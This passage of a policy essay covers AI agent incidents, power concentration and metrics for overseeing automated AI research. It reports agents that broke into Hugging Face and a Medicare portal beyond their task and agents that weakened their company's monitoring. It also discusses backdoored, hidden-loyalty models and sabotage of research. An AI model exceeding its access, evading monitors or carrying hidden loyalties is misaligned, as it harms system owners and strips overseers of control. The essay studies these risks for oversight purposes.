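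OpenAI also responded seriously, pausing some training of its latest models. In late August, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. In its account of the Hugging Face case, the company admitted that staff had seen warning signs in May. Mowshowitz, often a critic of the company, praised it for pausing an earlier internal deployment to build new safeguards and for telling the public about the problems.

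The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards in its cybersecurity tests to find out what the models could do. When it later ran similar tests with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. The Hugging Face intrusion is therefore weak evidence about how often a well-supervised coding agent would do the same. But a company that runs millions of agents can have incidents even at a very low rate, and the agent that got into the Medicare portal was only supposed to be researching health spending.

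The damage also stayed small partly because the agents happened to be looking mostly for test answers. They had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and later to a research cluster at OpenAI. Agents with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done much more damage before OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July.

Some of the disclosures were more voluntary than others. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and gone to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward. Outside researchers exposed the wiki posts. Anthropic searched for its own incidents only after OpenAI's had become news. OpenAI did volunteer the Medicare case to the agency, and the weakened monitoring is the clearest example of a company publishing something outsiders would probably never have found. But outsiders also cannot tell how many other incidents of that kind there were. One OpenAI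 employee told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

A long list of published incidents does not mean that a company is more dangerous than its rivals. Of the 24 cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that come from public documents, 21 are from Anthropic's system cards and three are from an OpenAI blog post. None is from Google, Meta or xAI, whose agents presumably misbehave sometimes too. If the public punishes companies for publishing incidents, it will see fewer reports even though just as many incidents occur.

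OpenAI has acknowledged that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like a conventional security breach. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts of the Hugging Face case, and that, as far as they know, everyone who examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

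Delayed reporting is risky even when the agent itself does little harm, though the objection is right that the companies could have hidden more than they did and that nobody was badly hurt. The weakness that OpenAI's agent found in the Medicare server was still there 84 days later, when the company's email arrived, and anyone else who found it could have used it. For the last 29 of those days, OpenAI had a record of the incident that the people responsible for the server lacked.

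## Whether the power ends up with a few people

Concentration of power is the danger that a few people can direct very capable AI systems without effective checks from others. It could come about through models that do exactly what someone asks, unlike the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents did something nobody at the company had asked for.

### How AI labour could weaken a check on leaders

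Anyone who runs a large organization depends on other people's cooperation. A chief executive who wanted to spy on politicians would need engineers to build the tools and analysts to read the intercepted material, and any of them could refuse, resign or tell a journalist. Soldiers have the same power over generals. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed.

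The more people a scheme needs, the more likely it is that one of them will stop or expose it. If each of n people has the same chance q of refusing or talking, and they decide independently, then:

chance that nobody refuses or talks = (1 − q)^n

If each person involved independently has a 5% chance of refusing to join a scheme or exposing it, a scheme that needs 50 people has about an 8% chance of going ahead quietly. With three people, the chance is about 86%. Real people don't decide independently, since leaders pick loyal staff and one refusal can encourage others, but needing fewer people would still make a scheme much more likely to go ahead quietly.

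AI agents could do the work of a company's engineers and analysts, leaving only the people who give the instructions. Stix and colleagues add that organised labour might have little leverage over a company that needs few workers, and that a company could train its AI systems not to strike. GovAI's paper warns of a similar risk in governments, where automating key state functions could reduce the human support someone needs to seize or consolidate power.

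Today's agents can't replace staff this completely, even in AI research. The check would probably weaken gradually, as companies hand over one kind of task after another.

A company could also gain an advantage without outsiders knowing. Its internal models are often months ahead of its public ones, and the gap can grow if those models speed up research. Stix and colleagues argue that outsiders might get no warning if better software drives the acceleration, because the company wouldn't need to build the new data centres that usually reveal such progress. They quote a comparison with wartime codebreakers, who changed the course of events with a capability that only a few people understood.

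Whoever sets the models' instructions would control that advantage. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a model receives before each user's request. Stix and colleagues point out that an employee who could write it freely could tell the model always to act in that employee's interest. In a milder real case they describe, the system prompt of xAI's Grok 3 at one point told the model to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer seemingly confirmed this. Outsiders had a chance to notice the instruction because Grok 3 was a public product, but they would have had no such chance with an internal model.

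### Loyal models, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study from the research group Forethought, describes how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. It considers heads of state and military officials as well as the leaders of AI companies. It identifies three things that would make a coup easier: AI systems loyal to individuals, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

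A leader could replace soldiers, officials or employees with AI systems that obey that leader instead of the law or the institution. A weak form of this loyalty may appear even when nobody intends it. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight models from eight AI companies whether a fictional firm should pay for projects such as a research programme. The firm's chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached a target. They told the model in two sentences whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and always instructed it to be objective.

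When the firm was about to miss the target and a cut could save the bonus, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget than when the bonus was already safe. For models that reported to the auditor, the increase was only 4.3 points. The bonus made no detectable difference to a purchase that didn't affect operating income.

The 3.8-point gap is small and statistically weak. Only five of the eight models, all fairly old, showed a clear effect when they reported to the chief executive. A follow-up with four models gave a stronger result, with a shift of 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's own supervisor and 4.2 points when it went to another executive. Nobody had told the models to favour anyone, so it may matter whom a company's internal agents report to, as well as what their instructions say.

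A hidden loyalty would be harder to detect. The model would appear to serve the company while serving whoever had tampered with its training, and if it helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish this from a simple backdoor, in which a secret phrase triggers behaviour that an attacker has trained into the model. Backdoors are already feasible. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models of very different sizes. But Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf across many situations. They expect this could change soon, and they count company insiders among the possible attackers. So although there is little reason to think today's models secretly serve anyone, companies already have reason to record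 who can alter their training data.

Exclusive access is the easiest of the three to imagine, because a company can create it for ordinary commercial reasons. Stix and colleagues describe models that the whole company can use, models reserved for selected teams, and models that only the leadership or even only the chief executive can use. A company worried about leaks to rivals might well limit access to a few people.

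In Stix and colleagues' scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next system. They may not intend any harm at first, but their aims could drift. They use the system to write persuasive material, find people's psychological weaknesses and run complicated schemes without human intermediaries or the usual paper trail. In the extreme case, they break into automated military systems or develop weapons in secret, and block any response before anyone can organise resistance. These last steps come from *AI-enabled coups*, so the two accounts shouldn't count as independent evidence.

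The beginning of this scenario is much more plausible than the coup at its end. An executive who wanted to profile a regulator or a journalist would need only a good model and a way to use it unobserved, while a coup would require AI far beyond today's and probably armed forces that already relied on it.

An AI system could in principle refuse to help, as a person might. Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. According to the blogger Belshaw, it asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. If models reliably refused such requests, they would restore some of the check that employees now provide.

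However, Anthropic writes the constitution and can rewrite it. Mowshowitz notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document doesn't specify who is in charge of changes or who must approve them, though he accepts that it is too early to make it hard to amend. An insider might also get around the refusals by using a helpful-only model. *AI-enabled power grabs*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, recommends restricting access to such models and monitoring how people inside AI companies use AI.

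### Within a company, between companies, and between company and state

Power could concentrate in a few people within a company, in one company at the expense of its rivals, or in a company at the expense of the state. These problems are separate, since a company might have excellent checks on its executives and still leave every rival far behind. Outsiders would need different facts to detect each.

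**Within a company**, the most basic fact is who has access to the strongest models. Charnock and colleagues want companies to report how many people have access, how senior they are, and any tiers of access. Limiting access to a few people makes theft and casual misuse less likely, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who could notice an abuse, so a small number is hard to interpret on its own. It would help to know whether people with different responsibilities, such as the security and safety teams, can use the same models as the executives and see what the executives do with them.

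Outsiders would also need to know who can change the models' system prompts or training, whether a second person must approve a change, and whether the company records changes. Stix and colleagues note that some organisations may let staff train their own variants of a model, which can be difficult to track.

Logging matters most for executives, because they are best placed to exempt themselves. A company could truthfully say that it logs all employees' use of its models while the chief executive works through a separate account, or while the only person who reads the logs reports to the chief executive. Outsiders should ask whether the logs cover executives and whether an auditor independent of the executives reads them. If a company uses a model to read the logs, So and Imas's results are a reason to have that model report to the board or an outside auditor.

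To judge whether one company is gaining power over others, outsiders would need to know how far its internal models lead the best ones available to everyone else. Giving that lead as a single number of months wouldn't be enough, since a model might be slightly ahead at writing and far ahead at breaking into computers. Charnock and colleagues suggest a broad description of how internal models differ from public ones, including any sudden jumps in areas such as cyber-offence.

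How a company divides its computing power is a useful second sign. If it moves many of its chips from serving customers to running internal agents, it has probably found that its models are worth more in-house. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report how they divide the computing they use to run models internally, averaged over a month. To judge a company's advantage over its rivals, outsiders would also need the split between customers, internal work and training. News of a sudden shift could push rivals to automate faster, so Charnock and colleagues suggest giving such details only to regulators or trusted third parties.

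Outsiders would want to know whether a company has capabilities that the government can't match or even test. Stix and colleagues think companies could acquire abilities traditionally associated with states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without being subject to elections or constitutional limits. A company could also gain influence without seeking it, if officials came to depend on its systems for advice. According to a survey that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. Most of that use is presumably mundane, but it gives the government, as well as the company's staff, a reason to care who can change a model's instructions.

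### Whether rivals, chips and customers would prevent it

Competition is the best reason to doubt that one company could dominate. The leading companies' public models are similarly capable. For example, OpenAI's best model narrowly beat Anthropic's in Scale AI's test of AI development tasks. GovAI's paper cites a May 2026 estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. The paper acknowledges that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power.

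Comparisons of public models understate a company's lead because they leave out models it hasn't released. If a company kept its best model in-house for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, an open model four months behind the public version would be ten months behind the company. The same lead also represents more progress when AI advances faster. At ten times the present speed, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's rate.

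Rivals' ability to catch up would then depend on whether better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of new discoveries slows it down. Economists measure this balance with r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1 after full automation, progress speeds up, and a leader would pull away from rivals with equal computing power. Those rivals would gain on the leader if r is below 1, because progress would fade. GovAI's paper reports central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. These estimates show that a runaway lead is possible but not that it is likely, because they rest on limited data and simplified models, and companies haven't reached full automation.

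The need for more chips could hold a leader back. GovAI's paper says that a software-driven intelligence explosion seems impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing as the largest training runs grow, but that nobody knows yet whether they do. Chips also give other countries some influence. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, an acceleration based only on software would strongly concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If it also depended on better chip technology, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share the power. An acceleration that needed new factories and much more industry would spread power even more widely.

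Customers are another limit, because a company that took away their computing power would lose revenue and draw attention. But customers may have few alternatives. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 figure that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Although the three compete, a business that leaves one will probably end up with another. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that it isn't enough for another product to exist in theory. People must also be able to understand a decision, change providers and obtain a review.

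Competition also does little to stop a few people from gaining power within a company. Three evenly matched companies could each have a chief executive whom nobody watches. Competition might make the problem worse, because companies that fear their rivals have a reason to restrict access to their strongest model.

A broader objection is that existing checks and balances would stop anyone who tried to take over. The host of an 80,000 Hours interview put this to Rose Hadshar, a co-author of *AI-enabled coups*. GovAI answers that such checks work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. This would be a good reply if AI became that capable, but whether it will is much of what is in dispute. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that such claims need to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correcting it would fail.

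The accounts of coups explain why people might not notice a growing advantage, but they offer less evidence that courts, armies and voters would be helpless once someone used it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* calls some of the mechanisms "decently likely", including AI replacing workers and feedback loops that give some actors a large lead. That seems reasonable, but a large lead is still several steps from control of a country. The risk of smaller abuses, such as using a secret model to outmanoeuvre a regulator, rests on fewer assumptions and would be reason enough to ask for the facts about access and logging.

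### Whether telling a government would help

Reporting these facts only to a government might strengthen the state instead of limiting anyone's power. Officials who learned which company had the best model could demand exclusive use of it. GovAI's paper warns that badly designed powers could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. *AI-enabled coups* includes heads of state among the people who might seize power, so a president who learned about a secret model could be more dangerous than the executive who built it.

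This objection is strong if companies inform only one office, but much weaker if they inform several bodies that don't answer to each other. If a regulator, a legislative committee that includes the opposition, and an independent assessor all received the same account of who can use a company's strongest model, none of them could easily hide a private arrangement from the others. Informing more bodies makes a leak more likely, but a leaked list of who has access would help a rival far less than a leaked training method.

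Even if several bodies had this information, they would still need the means to act on it. GovAI's paper suggests buying AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government, publishing information about how the government's AI systems should behave, and giving citizens and civil society timely access to AI that helps them detect and challenge unlawful uses. Opening models to rivals would spread power further, though 80,000 Hours notes that wide access to powerful AI has its own risks.

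Knowledge doesn't restrain anyone by itself. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which he said had happened "almost by accident". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had quoted his warning that AI companies were the next tier of risk and that their governance deserved "a lot of scrutiny". Both statements were public, but neither changed how much power he had.

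Specific facts are more useful than general warnings because someone can act on them. If a board learns that its chief executive's use of the strongest model isn't logged, it can order logging. A court can demand the records, and a whistleblower can point to a rule the company has broken. An executive who expects an auditor to read the logs may also behave better.

A body with the authority to act may still lack the power to do so. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. The board had the legal right to remove its chief executive, but it couldn't run the company without the employees. If AI did most of their work, a threat to leave would matter less. That could help a board remove a chief executive, or help a chief executive ignore the staff, depending on which of them controlled the models.

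## What companies could be asked to report

Boards, auditors and regulators can use a figure about internal AI work only if the company has recorded it, and they can compare two companies only if both count the same way. In spring 2026, several groups of researchers listed what companies should record. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Five come from experiments, two from staff surveys, and seven from records of daily work and from a company's accounts, staffing and policies.

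### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

Most of the figures that companies publish concern how much of the work AI does. Chan and colleagues also want to know whether human oversight keeps up. By their definition, people oversee AI research to the extent that they understand it and use that understanding to control it, for instance by catching errors in a model's code. They focus on the difference between two quantities:

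oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Suppose a company's agents make 100 changes a week that an expert ought to review. The experts have time for 80 but review only 50 because a launch is near. Of the 50 left unreviewed, the existing experts could review 30, but the company would need more experts or better tools for the other 20. Chan and colleagues distinguish oversight capacity, which is how much the experts could review, from oversight achieved, because companies may skip checks they have the capacity to do.

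Real companies can't measure the need for oversight so precisely, since people disagree about how much money and delay oversight is worth. Chan and colleagues therefore look at whether the need is rising or falling. Automation can widen or narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can watch them continuously, which human staff wouldn't accept. But agents also produce more work to check, and researchers who stop working directly with the code may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors.

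### Metrics from experiments and surveys

Three of the experimental metrics resemble tests that companies and outside groups already run. These metrics measure how well models do research tasks, how they compare with people and with teams of both, and how likely they are to cheat or commit sabotage.

A fourth measure, compute efficiency, is the yearly percentage reduction in the computing needed to reach a fixed score. If a company needed 100 units of computing last year and needs 40 now, the reduction is 60%. This tracks AI progress directly, but the gain may come from better data or larger training runs and have little to do with help from AI. Efficiency can also improve when the best achievable score does not.

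The fifth tests the company's oversight. Staff instruct a model to sabotage experiments, plant backdoors or manipulate test results in a copy of the company's working environment. They then report the percentage of attempts that the oversight system catches. A high score is good evidence that the system can catch the kinds of attack the staff thought of, but it doesn't measure how often a model would try such things without instructions.

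In one of the two surveys, staff would estimate how much AI speeds up their work, which people judge poorly. The other covers AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run, dividing computing power among teams or releasing a model. For each decision, the people involved would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that they adopted without significant changes. They would also record how they oversaw the AI. Their answers could reveal that models have begun to set a company's direction, which counting code could not. But Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

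### Metrics from daily work, accounts and policies

A company could use software to sort the activity on researchers' screens into categories, such as designing experiments, writing code, prompting agents and reviewing what agents produce, and report the mean and median share of time spent on each. A shift from writing code to directing agents would be strong evidence of automation, and the time spent on review would indicate how much oversight takes place. But these figures are informative only alongside a measure of output, because the amount of work to review may grow faster than the hours spent reviewing it. The software also can't distinguish careful reading from a document left open on the screen, and it misses time researchers spend thinking away from their computers.

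Companies could also report what share of AI-produced work has defects and how long the defects take to find, broken down by severity. To measure this, a company would take a random sample of the work, such as code changes or analyses of experiments. For each item, it would record whether and how a person reviewed it, what defects were found, how severe they were and when they were found. Comparing items that had different amounts of review could show whether the review helps.

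Both defect figures can mislead because they include only defects that someone has found. If a company stops looking, its defect rate falls. The average time taken to find defects leaves out any serious flaw that is still hidden at the end of the quarter, so it can look best when the company is missing the most. A company that thoroughly searches its old code will find flaws that are months old, which makes its average worse.

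Subversion incidents are attempts by AI systems to undermine real research work, for example by sabotaging an experiment, inserting a backdoor into production code or manipulating an evaluation. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report the number and severity of attempts, including failed ones, and record how they detected each one and whether it seemed deliberate. If detection stays the same, more incidents mean that more oversight is needed. But a company that monitors less of its agents' work may report fewer attempts even if it has more. Suppose one company monitors 90% of the work and finds 18 attempts, while another monitors 10% and finds four. If the unmonitored work is similar, the first company has had about 20 attempts and the second about 40.

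Misbehaviour may also be getting harder to detect. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models before release for the UK AI Security Institute. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they report that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they expected. A falling incident count is therefore weak evidence of better behaviour unless the company also shows that its monitors still work.

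Among the organisational metrics, the capital share of research spending has the most exact definition:

capital share = computing costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100%

A company that spends $6 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75%. The share should rise if AI takes over work that people used to do. But it would also rise to 83% if the company spent $10 billion on computing for a larger training run, and fall to 60% if the price of computing halved. The share is easy to calculate, but it shows little about automation unless the company separates the computing its agents use from the computing that trains new models. Another of the metrics, the distribution of computing across activities, provides that breakdown.

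A permission list comes closest to measuring how much autonomy a company grants its AI systems. It sets out which actions the systems may take, such as changing production code, starting training runs or reading sensitive data, and what human approval each one requires. Practice may differ from the list, for example if managers grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them.

The last organisational metric is the number of researchers by team and seniority, along with an estimate of how widely their performance varies. A falling headcount could mean AI is replacing researchers and fewer people are left to oversee it. But headcount could also rise until shortly before full automation, because AI makes each researcher more valuable.

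Most of these figures describe automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues add that progress may depend on one task that AI can't yet do, such as choosing the direction of research. Automating that task could speed up progress dramatically but hardly change the metrics.

### Other lists, and what each leaves out

Charnock and colleagues group what outsiders need to know about internal models into four categories. The first, capabilities, covers how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests of research skill, and how much of the company's internal computing they use. Usage covers the models' tasks, how long they run without human steering, and how much of their work experts review. Safety mitigations covers the controls and how the company has tested them. Governance covers banned uses, rules for staff, access, and how the company revises its practices.

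Recognising that answering everything would be a burden, Charnock and colleagues put four questions first:

- What concerning behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do the internal models' abilities broadly differ from those of the public models?
- What safety mitigations are in place?
- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and by what methods?

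Only the last question requires a number, so a company could answer the other three with general statements that nobody could dispute. The short list also omits two of the most useful questions in the full table: how long models run without human steering and who has access to them. If a regulator could add only one, the question about how long models run would be a good choice, because a company can answer it with a word such as "hours" without revealing a method.

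*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is guidance published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It asks companies for figures and a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that internal use is acceptably safe. The argument has to cover both AI systems that misbehave on their own and employees who misuse them. For each, the company considers means (could they do serious harm?), motive (would they want to?) and opportunity (would the controls let them?).

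Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about means to weaken as models improve. A company can't keep saying its model is too weak to sabotage research if it relies on that model to do research. Arguments about opportunity are strongest when the company regularly attacks its own controls. They think evidence about motive will matter most in the long run, since a very capable model with wide access could do harm if it chose to.

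The guidance requires a company to show only that internal use doesn't add meaningfully to the risk from AI that is already public. This standard focuses on what is different about internal models, but it gets easier to meet each time someone releases a more dangerous model.

The guidance is strong on timing. A company would report within 14 days if a change undermined its safety case. It would also report every three months, in case many small changes had added up. Charnock and colleagues similarly propose a report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They would also require a report for each new privileged use, even if the company thinks its existing safety case covers it.

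| Subject | Chan and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to act | Permission lists; AI's part in major decisions | Kinds of task; typical length of unsteered work | Internal uses and permissions |
| Human review | Type of review for a sample of AI's work | Share of training-pipeline changes that experts review | Monitoring and oversight systems |
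| Tests of controls | Share of staged sabotage that the company catches | How the company has stress-tested its safeguards | Security tests and attempts to defeat controls |
| Deliberate misbehaviour | Number and severity of attempts | Behaviours the company watches for, and planned responses | Logs of observed misbehaviour |
| Ordinary mistakes | Defect rate and time to discovery | No question in the table | Outside the guidance |
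| Access | Number of researchers, but not who has access | Rough number and seniority of users | Number of users at each level of access |

All three lists cover what models may do, how the company tests its controls and how it handles misbehaviour. They differ most on mistakes. Delaney and colleagues call errors important but leave them out to focus on intentional harm. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart. When OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring in October, OpenAI couldn't say whether the cause was harmless over-persistence. If a reporting rule covered only deliberate acts, a company would have to decide what its model had intended before it knew whether to report.

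The UK AI Security Institute worries that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safety measures. To see whether this was happening, a government would need to know when a model's safety testing starts and ends, and when the model starts privileged work. Neither Chan and colleagues' metrics nor Charnock and colleagues' table includes those dates, though companies must already have them. The institute says it wants to develop best practice with the industry and isn't seeking to impose requirements.

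### Two reports from an invented company

Suppose a company called Larkfield reports these figures for two successive quarters.

| Measure | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Research work that AI does with only high-level supervision | 20% | 45% |
| Training-pipeline changes that an expert reviews | 95% | 60% |
| Median time to find a serious defect | 2 days | 9 days |

A regulator could safely infer that the share of pipeline changes without expert review had risen from 5% to 40%. But the table omits the total number of changes, so the regulator couldn't tell whether Larkfield had cut back on expert review or had let its agents' changes grow faster than review did. If Larkfield made 500 changes in each quarter, its experts reviewed 475 in the first and 300 in the second. If it made 500 and then 1,000, they reviewed 475 and then 600, while the number of unreviewed changes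 rose from 25 to 400.

The regulator could also estimate how many serious defects are present but undiscovered at any one time:

undiscovered defects = new defects per day × average days to discovery

If one serious defect appears each day and the average delays are close to the medians, about two defects would have been present at any time in the first quarter and nine in the second. A nine-day delay is also long enough for a faulty data filter to affect a large part of a training run.

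This doesn't show that automation caused the delay. If Larkfield found only five serious defects a quarter, a single case could account for the whole change. For example, discovery times of 1, 2, 2, 9 and 30 days have a median of 2, but changing one of the 2s to a 12 raises the median to 9. The median may also have risen because Larkfield took the good step of searching its old code and found defects that had been there since the spring.

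The figures also don't show that Larkfield's research has sped up or that its models have become more capable. Managers may have decided to supervise the models less. The unreviewed changes may all concern small experiments whose models nobody uses. A rival that reports reviewing 90% of changes isn't necessarily safer, because it may count a glance as a review.

The regulator should therefore ask for the number of changes and defects, the date each serious defect entered the code, and which unreviewed changes could affect a major model. It should also ask whether the defects were in reviewed or unreviewed work, but interpret the answer carefully. If Larkfield sends its riskiest changes to experts, the reviewed changes may contain more defects even though the review is helping.

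Three figures moving together in a worrying direction are still a good reason to act before all the answers are known. If Larkfield's safety case relied on expert review, the fall to 60% would have undermined it, and under Delaney and colleagues' guidance a new report would have been due within 14 days. A regulator with the authority could also reasonably ask Larkfield to restore expert review for changes that affect its next major model. If the explanation turned out to be innocent, the extra review would have taken some experts' time.

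### When a number should lead to action

Larkfield's table doesn't show at what point its automation became excessive. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) make this objection to metrics in general in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of its published figures would lead it to limit automation. They also cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, many of whom doubted that anyone could define effective red lines. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger people are worried about.

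Bodkin and colleagues would test people's understanding instead. Auditors with expert knowledge and long-term access to the company would study a piece of work, such as a change to a training method. They would then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to a thesis defence. The staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For every important part of the design, the code and the research process, at least one person would have to show a thorough understanding. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the field knows.

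If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Staff could appeal, and the company couldn't punish individuals for a poor result.

There is some reason to think programmers' understanding of their work is declining. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well and weren't significantly faster on average. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." An audit would show whether anyone involved in work like this understands it well enough to notice a bad change.

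The audits wouldn't need to cover everything. If a share f of a company's work would fail, and auditors pick n pieces at random, then:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 25% of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance would still be 58%. A single failure is a good reason to fix that piece of work, but it doesn't show that understanding has collapsed across the company. The number of failures is more informative, because 17 audits would find about four on average at the 25% rate and fewer than one at the 5% rate.

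Comprehension audits only partly answer the objection. They replace a numerical threshold with an auditor's judgement of what counts as adequate understanding. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules are immature because no company has tried them. A team could also fully understand a dangerous project. Still, the audits would measure something the other lists miss, and a company could start with a trial that had no penalty for failure.

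More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "pace" automated AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) thought "pace" could cover almost any policy. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, their paper for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes an if-then version. The government would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would push it to move computing and staff from those activities to serving customers, building applications, or making AI and society safer.

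An advantage of agreeing on thresholds early is that people don't have to agree on forecasts. Someone who thinks AI will never automate most research loses little by accepting a rule that applies only if it does. Fist and colleagues also argue that even with this kind of pacing, AI progress could be much faster than it is today. But they don't say where the thresholds should be, which is the hardest part.

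They also recommend against legally requiring companies to publish the automation metrics, preferring legal duties focused on risk management. This creates a problem for if-then pacing, because a company close to a threshold could stop volunteering its metrics. Their plan to place government staff inside the companies might solve this, if the companies let those staff see the same data.

No threshold will mark an exact boundary between safe and unsafe. For a company like Larkfield, a workable rule might be that if experts review fewer than 90% of the changes affecting a major model, agents lose permission to make such changes until the share recovers. The 90% figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but Larkfield would know the rule in advance, and the restriction would apply only to the kind of change that was getting too little review.

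### How companies could game the measures

Once a figure has consequences, companies have a reason to improve it even if the work stays the same. Suppose Larkfield makes 100 pipeline changes and experts review 60. If it splits each reviewed change into five small ones and leaves the others whole, it can report that experts reviewed 300 of 340 changes, which raises the share from 60% to 88% without any additional review.

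Reviews can also become shallower without any intent to deceive. Bodkin and colleagues examined code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Where they detected no AI use, people reviewed about 80% of changes both in early 2024 and in the first half of 2026, but by June 2026 they wrote less than half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. For changes with signs of AI use, the comment rate had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 level. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since cleaner code needs fewer of them, and frontier developers may work differently. Even so, the share of changes reviewed can stay steady while the way people review them changes a lot.

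| Measure | How a company could game it | What to ask for as well |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of pipeline changes | Split up reviewed changes, approve without reading, or define the pipeline narrowly | Lines per change, time per review, and how many planted errors reviewers catch |
| Time to find serious defects | Call serious defects minor, start the clock late, or stop searching old code | Rules for severity, and the date each defect entered the code |
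| Subversion incidents | Monitor less, or call attempts misunderstandings | Share of work monitored, and results of staged sabotage |
| Capital share | Move product costs into or out of research | Amounts spent on staff, training runs and internal agents |
| Researchers' time | Count time with a review window open as review | Amount of work reviewed per hour |
| AI's part in major decisions | Consult a model informally and leave it off the form | The model's logs from the days before the decision |
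| Permission lists | Write strict rules and grant routine exceptions | Number of exceptions, and how often people refuse a request |
| Comprehension audits | Cram, or employ someone whose job is to explain the work to auditors | Records showing who understood the work when the company approved it |

Bodkin and colleagues anticipate that staff might cram for the test, so they want short notice and would give credit only for what staff understood when they did the work. A company could also employ someone just to explain the work, which would be harder to rule out because the test requires only one person to understand each part. Auditors could insist that this person had the authority to reject the change.

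If-then pacing would tempt companies to relabel their research. In an example from Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), pacing cuts research on making models more capable from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. A company could call some of that research safety work or product development. Dean and Larsen think their basic method of logging and classifying computing could not withstand determined cheating, but they argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%.

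A limit on the share would also weaken as the company grew. If its total computing increased 3.3-fold, 20% of the new total would equal 66% of the old one, and research on capabilities could continue at its former scale. A regulator would need to know the company's total computing as well as the percentage.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would treat doubtful cases as capabilities research, because wrongly restricting harmless work damages the scheme less than leaving capabilities research unrestricted. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does as capabilities research, because it would leave a company no way to use its remaining computing power for safety or to give outsiders access to its models. Any narrower rule lets companies argue about what it covers, so the exemptions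 need to be few and easy to check.

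## Who should see the information, and what disclosure costs

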